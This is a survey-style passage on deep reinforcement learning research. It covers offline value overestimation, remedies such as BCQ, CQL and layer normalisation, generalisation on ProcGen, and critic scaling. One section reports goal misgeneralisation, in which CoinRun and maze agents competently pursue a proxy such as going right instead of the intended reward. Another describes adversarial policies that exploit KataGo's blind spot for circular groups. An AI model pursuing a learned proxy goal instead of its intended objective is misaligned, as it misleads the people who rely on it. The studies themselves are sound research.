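"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" describes three tests on the Hopper task in which a DDPG agent learned only from transitions gathered by another agent. DDPG is an actor-critic method whose actor moves towards actions the critic rates highly. The first test used a million varied transitions from the other agent's whole training run, and the second used a million from a trained expert. In the third, the two agents trained at the same time on the same stored transitions. In all three tests, the agent that didn't act did much worse than the one that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.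 With the expert data, it soon learned to take actions the expert never took.

### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) investigated the surprising performance gap between two agents that learn from the same data. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the active agent plays and fills the replay buffer. The passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but never contributes data.

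The passive agents generally performed far worse than the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Their values were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

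Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping was responsible by giving the passive network the same targets as the active one. The overestimation relative to the active network disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only a little. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the errors but was not their main cause.

In another version, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with regression on observed returns. The regression error on the data was low, so the network accurately estimated the values of actions the policy usually took. But its estimates for rarely taken actions were poor, and a few overestimates were enough to ruin the greedy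 policy.

Several changes to the data show how much those rare actions matter:

- When the active agent explored more, the passive agent's relative performance improved. Randomness in the game itself, which adds no new actions to the data, had no substantial effect.
- A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the decline.
- When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50 per cent it vanished.

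The function approximator also affects how well the passive agent performs. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, which rules out insufficient training as the cause. When it shared all the active network's layers except the last and trained only that one, it performed as well as the active agent, though the shared features came from an agent that could test its own choices. Among networks trained in full, the performance gap between the two agents on small control tasks tended to shrink with width and grow with depth.

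Missing data and approximation therefore cause the failure together. Sparse data leave some values unconstrained, and the network fills them in with estimates that further training on the same data doesn't correct. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularisation or another inductive bias prevents it. This may not hold for much larger datasets, since earlier offline agents did well on the complete record of a training run, about 200 million transitions, whereas the standard buffer in this study held one million.

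### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

One remedy is to trust the network's values only near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset. A second network can adjust these actions slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. In the chain example, the model would never propose $b$, so the inflated value of $b$ would not affect the targets or the policy.

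Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with values stored in a table, this kind of restriction gives a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data, starting from any state in the dataset. With a network, the method relies on two kinds of generalisation. The generative model must identify which actions are similar to those in the data for each state, and the critic must be accurate for small departures from them. Kumar and colleagues point out that the data's policy is hard to model when the data come from several sources. The restriction also rules out good actions that are missing from the data.

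### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that gathered the data and $y$ is the bootstrapped target. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty pushes down whichever actions have the highest estimates. The term after it pushes up the actions in the data.

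The effect is easiest to see in a simpler version that pushes down the actions of a given policy $\pi$. In a table, each update then gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the data contain one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the new policy reverses these shares. The rare action's estimated value falls by $8\alpha$ and the common one's rises by $0.89\alpha$, so the new policy's average value falls by $7.1\alpha$. Individual values may still be too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated average value is a lower bound on its true value if $\alpha$ is large enough.

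The formula divides by $\beta$, and the proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. If an action never appears and values are stored in a table, the penalty can lower its value indefinitely. In a network, lowering that value also lowers the values of similar actions in the data, which the TD loss then raises. CQL therefore needs a network that can distinguish actions in the data from those missing from it. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear models and some networks that behave almost linearly, but not to deep networks in general.

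CQL's estimates on the three Hopper datasets were 7 to 43 below the true values. On data from a single policy, it scored about as well as the best earlier methods or slightly better. Its advantage was much larger on mixtures of random and expert data, where it scored 110.5 on Hopper, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method. However, too much caution can hurt performance. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows CQL's performance falling on two other simulated robots as the share of random data rises.

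### Bounding extrapolation with layer normalisation

A third remedy changes the network so that its estimates can't grow without limit away from the data. *Layer normalisation* rescales the activations in a layer, separately for each input, to have a mean of zero and a fixed variance. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, apply it in the critic. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the normalised layer and $w$ the output weights, then

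$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))\| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|.$$

The last step assumes the normalised vector has length at most 1. With standard layer normalisation over $d$ units, the length is about $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|$, or $16\|w\|$ for 256 units. Either bound holds for every action, however far from the data. To illustrate this, Ball and colleagues trained small networks on points around a circle. Outside the circle, the output of an ordinary ReLU network kept rising, while that of the normalised network levelled off.

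The inequality doesn't make the extrapolated values correct, and the bound can rise if training increases $w$. In the chain example, a cap of 2 would prevent the estimate of 30, but $b$ could still look better than $a$. Ball and colleagues can accept such errors because their agent also gathers new experience, which makes up half of each training batch. The agent can try unfamiliar actions and learn what they are worth. Without normalisation, the critic's values sometimes diverged even with this new data.

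Bounding value estimates isn't enough when an agent can't gather new data, so *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* combines layer normalisation and larger rewards with a penalty on the values of infeasible actions. This makes the estimates decrease outside the range of the data.

### Whether the values or the policy limit performance

These remedies mostly address the critic, but an agent can have a useful critic and still act badly. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated value learning from policy learning by first training a value function and then deriving a policy from it. They varied the amount of data for each stage independently across several value-learning and policy-learning methods and eight environments, with 15,488 runs in total.

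The choice of policy-learning method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. One popular policy-learning method, AWR, imitates the actions in the data and gives more weight to those with high estimated values. Another, DDPG+BC, moves the policy towards actions with higher estimated values and penalises it for departing from the data. Park and colleagues found that DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99 when both used the same value-learning method.

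AWR and DDPG+BC perform differently partly because AWR can only blend actions from the data, while DDPG+BC can go slightly beyond them. Some extrapolation by the critic is therefore useful if the policy stays close enough to the data. AWR also overfits small datasets because a few transitions with very large weights can dominate its training.

Park and colleagues then measured how much the actions of learned policies differed from those of expert policies on six tasks. They did this for training states, held-out states from the same dataset and states the learned policy visited. When the agents continued training with new experience, often only the difference on visited states shrank, and this difference was also the best predictor of performance. The policies had apparently learned about as much as they could on familiar states, but generalised poorly to new ones. The measure is imperfect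 because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good.

A further test suggests that the critic often generalised better than the policy. At each new state, Park and colleagues adjusted the policy's action by

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ is now a step size and the critic stays frozen. This improved performance on many tasks, so the critic must have held useful information that the policy had not absorbed. Datasets that covered more states also generally helped, even when the extra coverage came from adding noise to an expert's actions.

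The main exception was a large maze with sparse rewards and long, imperfect trajectories, where the quality of the value function mattered more.

### Long tasks

In a follow-up, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied long tasks. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult simulated-robot tasks and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

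Park and colleagues isolated the cause with a simpler experiment, a "combination lock" in which each state has one correct action and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so the network didn't have to extrapolate to missing actions. They compared DQN with one-step targets to a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, the two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values. These errors grew with distance from the goal, and larger networks or lower learning rates barely reduced them.

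Bootstrapping over many steps can therefore make value learning the bottleneck again, even with complete data. On the robot tasks, adding up several rewards before bootstrapping often improved results with the same network size. On other tasks, it helped to split the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them. Park and colleagues' method SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both values and policy, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it fully solved none of them.

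Shortening the horizon has its own risks. Multi-step targets implicitly assume that the recorded actions are nearly optimal over short stretches. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task where a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty just after the learner's window ends. A learner that ignores everything beyond the window can't account for the penalty, however much data it has. The example doesn't apply directly to multi-step targets that end in a bootstrapped estimate, because that estimate can include the later penalty.

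*Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once, lets the critic use multi-step targets without this bias. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that chunking shortens the horizon only by a constant factor, and so adds a higher-level planner. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) instead uses a learned model to predict the outcome of whole chunks, which greatly improves the performance of model-based methods on long tasks.

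For goal-reaching tasks, *Transitive RL* (2025) learns the value of a long path by combining the values of its two halves. A path of 1,024 steps then needs 10 rounds of combination, whereas one-step TD learning passes the value back through about a thousand estimates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains the short segments first, so that the longer ones build on more reliable values, and obtains more precise long-range estimates than *Transitive RL*. This procedure alone recovers only the values of the recorded behaviour, so the method adds a separate multi-step objective to find better routes that join parts of different trajectories.

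## Behaviour in environments not seen in training

An agent that gathers its own data can correct its value estimates for the actions it tries, but only in the environments where it trains. In a new environment, such as an unfamiliar video game level, its behaviour depends on which features of the training environments its networks learned to use.

Suppose a coin worth a reward of 1 always lies next to a wall. A linear value function has one input for the coin and one for the wall. The coin input is 1 when the coin is in view. The wall input is 2 when the wall is in view, because the wall takes up more of the screen. Both inputs are otherwise 0, and the estimate is

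$$V = w_c\,c + w_m\,m,$$

where $c$ is the coin input and $m$ the wall input. Any weights with $w_c + 2w_m = 1$ fit the training levels perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so it ends at $w_c = 0.2$ and $w_m = 0.4$. The estimate is then 0.2 for a coin without a wall and 0.8 for a wall without a coin. The reward function is correct and the training error is zero, but most of the value has gone to the wall.

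If some training levels showed the coin and the wall separately, only $w_c = 1$ and $w_m = 0$ would fit. Even a few such levels would be enough, given sufficient training.

### ProcGen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProcGen, the set of 16 games mentioned earlier, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level's layout, background and enemy positions, so the number of possible levels is almost unlimited. Agents usually train on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, and are then tested on levels drawn from the full range.

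Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on training levels. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time, much as they would in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels but scored poorly on random sequences of levels, because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

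*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports PPO's scores after training on 200 easy levels. The table compares some of these scores with those Cobbe and colleagues obtained from a policy that could not see the screen.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, full range of levels | Policy without sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 1 |
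| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 2.5 |

On Dodgeball and Maze, the agents did hardly better in the test environments than a policy that receives no observations, and on Heist they did worse than that policy. On CoinRun and StarPilot, most of what they had learned carried over to the test environments.

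### Levels that look alike but have different values

Raileanu and Fergus trace part of this overfitting to the value function. They compare two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent must reach a goal somewhere to its right. Both levels begin with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right action is the same in both. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With a reward of 10 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.999$, the starting values are

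$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The agent sees only part of a level at a time, so the opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. If a critic ignores the background, its best prediction is about 9.64 for both levels, which is off by 0.13 each time. It can remove this error by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue background means a long one, but that rule is useless in new levels. If the actor shares layers with the critic, the actor's choices may also come to depend on the background.

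With this discount factor the error is small, so memorising these two levels reduces the critic's loss much less than correcting its larger errors does. But Raileanu and Fergus found signs of memorisation in trained agents. During one Ninja level, the values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line, as they would if the agent had encoded the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. It predicted values less accurately but played new levels better.

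In experiments that varied the number of training levels, agents with a higher value loss tended to score better in the test. This correlation alone doesn't show that sharing layers between the actor and critic is harmful, because more training levels would make values harder to fit and policies more general even if the two shared no layers.

### What separate networks gained

Giving the actor and critic separate networks doesn't solve the problem on its own. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which such agents learned far less even on the training levels. They think this happens because policy gradients are too sparse and noisy to teach a network useful features from images, while the value loss normally gives a steadier signal.

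DAAC, their algorithm with separate networks, therefore gives the actor's network a second task, which is to predict the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. In both Ninja levels, wasting one step lowers the return by about 0.01, so learning to predict the advantage does little to make the network distinguish the levels. An extension, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network can't predict from them which of two observations came earlier in an episode. This makes the features less likely to encode how many steps remain.

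Raileanu and Fergus trained each algorithm ten times on all 16 games and expressed its scores as percentages of PPO's. On the test levels, DAAC scored 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7, so the extension added little. PPG, an earlier algorithm that separates the policy and value networks but still uses value gradients to train the policy network, scored 152.2. On the training levels, PPG scored higher than DAAC, at 144.5 against 131.0. One would expect this if value gradients help an agent learn its training levels but make its policy less general.

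Two further comparisons support this explanation. One version of DAAC kept the separate critic but trained the actor's network to predict values instead of advantages. Another used a single network to predict both values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC in the test on most games. But they also did worse on the training levels, so part of DAAC's gain comes from better learning in general. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

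The results for single games also show why a smaller gap between training and test scores needn't mean better generalisation. On BigFish, IDAAC scored 21.8 in training and 18.5 in the test, far above PPO on both. On Maze, the gap shrank from 3.6 with PPO to 0.8 with IDAAC, mainly because the training score fell from 9.1 to 6.4, while the test score rose only from 5.5 to 5.6. On Heist, IDAAC's test score of 3.5 only matched that of the policy without sight.

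IDAAC's average was the best published test result on ProcGen in 2021. Later papers, such as *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024), report improvements from other changes. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) still describe overfitting to the training environments as a key problem. They trained a network to predict from an agent's weights how well it would generalise, then added this prediction to PPO's loss, which improved generalisation. Their CoinRun agents were small and trained on only 20 levels, so these experiments don't show how well the strongest current agents would generalise.

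### Copying a trained agent into a fresh network

If early TD targets damage a network's features, a new network that learns only from the trained agent should avoid the damage. Lyle and colleagues tested this with *distillation*, which trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one.

Lyle and colleagues first distilled DQN agents on four Atari games into two kinds of student network. One learned the teacher's values for all actions, while the other learned only which action the teacher took. To test robustness, they added random noise to the screen and checked whether the network still chose the same action. They also blended two screens and checked whether the action matched the choice for either original. Both kinds of student were more consistent than the teacher. The students that copied actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's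 score in three of the four games.

On ProcGen, the teachers were PPO agents trained on ten levels per game. The students learned to match the teachers' action probabilities on stored transitions and never played the game during training. Their test scores were significantly higher than the teachers' on *bigfish*, *caveflyer*, *chaser*, *climber* and *bossfight*. Across the benchmark, the students' gap between training and test scores was about the same as the teachers' or smaller.

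The student copies the teacher's policy on the teacher's own data, so its better generalisation must come from how it trained. It never fits a TD target, so the result is consistent with the idea that such targets weaken generalisation, which the measurements of update rank also suggested. But distillation also keeps the student's targets fixed and makes all the data available from the start, whereas the teacher's early training relied on a small and changing sample. Lyle and colleagues credit both the absence of TD gradients and the fixed targets.

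Action probabilities may also be easier to learn from than the noisy rewards behind a policy gradient. Distilling agents whose critics learned from complete returns instead of TD targets could separate these causes. If their students improved just as much, TD targets would not be the main cause.

Raileanu and Fergus's explanation doesn't depend on bootstrapping. They define the target for DAAC's critic as the full discounted reward for the rest of the episode, and the critic's predictions still rose steadily during the Ninja level. Training can therefore lead a critic to memorise levels even when its targets are exact. This also complicates the evidence from update rank, since Lyle and colleagues treated DAAC's critic as trained only by TD. If Lyle and colleagues used the target that Raileanu and Fergus define, the critic's high update rank may reflect the value function itself rather than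 bootstrapping. The effects of the value function and of bootstrapping could occur together in ordinary PPO, where the policy and critic share layers and the targets are partly bootstrapped.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that overfits may get stuck in a new level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes another failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent still acts competently but pursues something other than the reward.

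The main experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Langosco et al., 2022) uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The trained agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, so the reward didn't determine which one the network learned.

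Agents that ignore the coin still sometimes run into it, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of hazards. Langosco and colleagues calculated their own baseline from how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than that, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training.

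Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese during testing, the agents still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

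Two other experiments show what the agents learned when the training data left the goal ambiguous:

- Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.
- In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a good guide to reward in training, and happened more often than the reward itself.

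### How the actor and critic differ

In CoinRun, the critic also failed to learn that the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues compared its value predictions on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predicted values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This resembles the linear example, where most of the value was attributed to the wall.

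The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, and its value was highest just to the left of it, where the coin had been in training. An actor seeking the states that the critic rated highest would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached it, because it had learned to move right.

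Both rules work in training because the episode ends at the wall, so neither network receives data about what lies beyond it. PPO uses the critic only to train the actor, and the finished policy doesn't use it. A critic that valued the coin correctly in every new level would therefore not correct an actor that had learned to go right, and the critic's mistake in the test levels can't directly cause the actor's behaviour there. The experiment shows that the two networks generalise differently, but not which difference between them, such as their training signals or outputs, is responsible.

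### Circular groups in Go

Go programs allow a more direct test of whether a network's architecture causes a blind spot. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. Training uses the results of finished games as value targets, so bootstrapping is unlikely to cause errors.

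*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a chain of stones that closes into a loop, then surrounds and captures the whole chain. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent won all 1,000 games it played against a version of KataGo that did not use search. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, and they also easily learn to defend such a chain.

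KataGo and, as far as is known, the other Go programs with the same weakness used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so distant points influence each other only through many layers. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails when the group is a large loop.

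Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, in which every point on the board can influence every other within a single layer. They trained the 16-layer network through self-play until it reached about the level of top human players when its search examined 32,768 positions per move. They then adapted the original adversary to the new program. The adversary won 78 per cent of games, even when the program searched twice as many positions, again by capturing circular groups. The transformer misjudged such groups even on 11-by-11 boards.

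Convolution is therefore not necessary for this blind spot, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Architecture could still affect how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that has transformer layers between its convolutional ones. Both had ten blocks and trained on the same million games between strong human players. Each then played 720 games against the original adversary from positions that already contained a circular group. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44 per cent of its games and the hybrid in 23.91 per cent. The hybrid also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the stones in circular groups.

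Because the training data were the same, this difference is good evidence that architecture matters against a fixed attack. But the adversary had learned to beat a convolutional network, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against the hybrid. Retraining can make a large difference. Before Tseng and colleagues adapted the adversary to their transformer, it won only 2.5 per cent of games, although the transformer was searching far fewer positions than in the later test.

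Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games to the adversary, which suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the failure either. A simpler explanation for both cases is that circular groups are rare in the training data, whether the players are programs or people.

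Adding examples to training helped less in Go than it did with the coin. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with circular groups, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, one of which beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo rarely lost to earlier adversaries, but the last adversary beat it in 42 per cent of games when it searched the same number of positions.

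The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. A human would see these as small variations on one idea, but the networks' defences against one attack did not reliably work against another. By contrast, CoinRun agents only had to learn that a familiar object mattered wherever it appeared, and nobody was searching for levels in which they would still fail.

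KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's developer, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's convolutional networks misjudged such groups despite being far stronger than the amateurs who can defend them, so the new network's greater overall strength doesn't guarantee that it judges them correctly.

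## What network size, architecture and loss function change

A critic that learns by bootstrapping produces its own training targets, so a network too small to represent the values well also trains on poor targets. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied how this problem depends on network size. They trained critics with 256 to 4,096 units per layer on simulated robots, using batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. They measured the TD error on the training data and on held-out transitions from the same distribution.

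Larger batches generally lowered the training error. But in networks with 256 or 512 units per layer, the held-out error stopped falling or rose as the batches grew. Fu and colleagues call this effect *TD-overfitting*. Wider networks could use much larger batches before it occurred.

In ordinary overfitting, a network has enough capacity to fit the noise in its training data. Here the larger networks had lower errors on both sets of data, so excess capacity can't be the cause. Fu and colleagues argue that a narrow network can't change its estimates for some transitions without changing many others. These unwanted changes enter the targets when the target network next updates. A large batch averages out noise in the gradient, so each update follows the current targets more closely, which does more harm if the targets are poor.

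To test this explanation, they trained a second network alongside the critic, much as Ostrovski and colleagues did in the tandem experiments. This *passive critic* learned to match the main critic's targets but supplied none itself. When the main critic had 512 units per layer, the held-out error stayed high even for a passive critic with 2,048 units. When the main critic had 2,048 units, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 matched its targets well. Some passive critics were too small to fit their targets fully, but this mattered much less than which network had produced the targets.

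The poor targets therefore cause most of the held-out error, regardless of the size of the network that fits them. But the experiment doesn't measure how far the targets are from the true values. A narrow critic's targets may just be harder to predict on new transitions, and Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues found that a lower Bellman error can accompany less accurate values.

### Dividing computation between size and updates

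With more computing power, an agent can use a larger network or a higher update-to-data ratio. Fu and colleagues fitted formulas to their runs to guide this choice. The largest batch that avoids TD-overfitting is roughly

$$B = \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}\,(1 + bN^{-\beta})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the update-to-data ratio, $N$ is the size of the network and the other letters are positive constants. The batch should grow with the network, up to a limit, and shrink as updates become more frequent. At a ratio of 8, the best batch size varied about 40-fold across network sizes. The formula is off by 49 per cent on average, but such errors cost little. A batch two to four times the predicted size increased the amount of experience needed by 18 per cent.

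The experience $D$ needed to reach a given return follows a similar pattern, with new constants:

$$D = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{d}{N}\right)^{q}.$$

Total computation is proportional to $\sigma N D$. For a fixed $D$, it is lowest when $p(c/\sigma)^p = q(d/N)^q$, so if $p$ and $q$ are equal, the two terms $(c/\sigma)^p$ and $(d/N)^q$ should be equal. If each term is 100,000 steps, enlarging only the network can save at most 100,000 steps, because the update term $(c/\sigma)^p$ stays the same.

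Fu and colleagues tested the formulas on compute budgets they had not used to fit them. Scaling only the network required 11 per cent more experience on average than following the formulas, and scaling only the number of updates required 26 per cent more. A larger network with a mild increase in updates is often a good starting point. Fu and colleagues varied only network width and tested only simulated robots, so the constants may not apply to other problems.

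### Measuring a preference for simple functions

The critics in those experiments already had architectures designed for large sizes. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report that the actor-critic method SAC did worse on three humanoid tasks when its ordinary fully connected networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. They argue that large networks avoid overfitting only if they are biased towards simple functions.

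They measure this preference before training. They give a network random weights, compute its output on a grid of 90,000 points with two inputs, and decompose the result into waves. If $A_k$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$, the function's complexity $c$ is its average frequency. The *simplicity score* $s$ is the average of $1/c$ over 100 sets of random weights:

$$c = \frac{\sum_k k A_k}{\sum_k A_k}, \qquad s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c}\right].$$

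For example, if nine tenths of the total is at frequency 0 and one tenth at frequency 2, the average frequency is 0.2, which gives a score of 5. Moving that tenth to frequency 1 would double the score. The measurement relies on earlier findings that networks starting out with simpler functions tend to learn simpler ones.

SimBa, the architecture from Lee and colleagues, rescales each input using a running mean and variance. The features then pass through residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, so a direct linear path runs through the network. SimBa also applies layer normalisation within each block and before the output.

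On hard humanoid and dog tasks, where returns go up to about 1,000, adding residual connections to an ordinary network raised the average return by 50. Adding layer normalisation raised it by 150, and adding all the components together raised it by 550. With SimBa, SAC also improved as the networks grew. Making the critic larger, especially wider, generally helped, while making the actor larger tended to hurt. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the actor has a simpler function to learn. Zhu and colleagues, and Feng and Zhong, proved that the policy is simpler than the value function in certain environments.

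### Fixed-length weights and missing connections

SimBa's successor, SimbaV2 (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*), also limits the size of the weights. It rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update and keeps the features at length 1 too. When weights grow freely, the same gradient step has less and less effect, because it turns a weight vector of length 10 only about a tenth as far as one of length 1. In SimBa, the size of the gradient relative to the weights drifted up in the earlier layers and down in the output layers, while in SimbaV2 it stayed stable.

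Across 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 2 to 8 increased SimbaV2's score to 0.911, without the periodic resets that many agents need at high ratios. On hard humanoid tasks, SimBa stopped improving as its critic grew, but SimbaV2 kept improving up to the largest critic tested, with 17.8 million parameters. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and uses a different loss function, but a version with these two changes and without the fixed lengths didn't benefit from higher update-to-data ratios.

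In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a random share of SimBa's connections before training and never restored them. Without pruning, SimBa networks performed worse as they grew beyond about 17 million parameters. But networks that had 109 million parameters before pruning improved as the share removed rose towards 90 per cent, with returns up to 40 per cent higher than without pruning. Light pruning slightly helped networks of the default size, about 4.5 million parameters, but heavy pruning made them much worse.

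Switching from an ordinary network to SimBa raised the simplicity score from 5.8 to 6.3, and pruning added another 0.3 to 0.4.

### Whether simplicity causes the gains

Architectures with higher simplicity scores generally scaled better, but the changes that raise the score have other effects. In Ma and colleagues' large networks, pruning raised the feature rank, reduced the share of dormant units, kept the weights smaller and made the gradients of different transitions less alike. Resetting the weights helped the large unpruned networks but not the pruned ones, which suggests pruning had already prevented much of the loss of plasticity. Any of these effects might explain the better returns.

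The score also comes from a function that no agent uses, an untrained network with two inputs between −100 and 100. A trained SimBa agent has many more inputs, scaled to a variance of 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that training can also change a network's frequencies a great deal.

Fourier features help even though they should lower an untrained network's simplicity score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that simplicity is what matters. Like pruning, they weaken interference between transitions, so weaker interference is at least as plausible an explanation as simplicity. Both explanations could hold if small critics mostly underfit and large ones mostly overfit.

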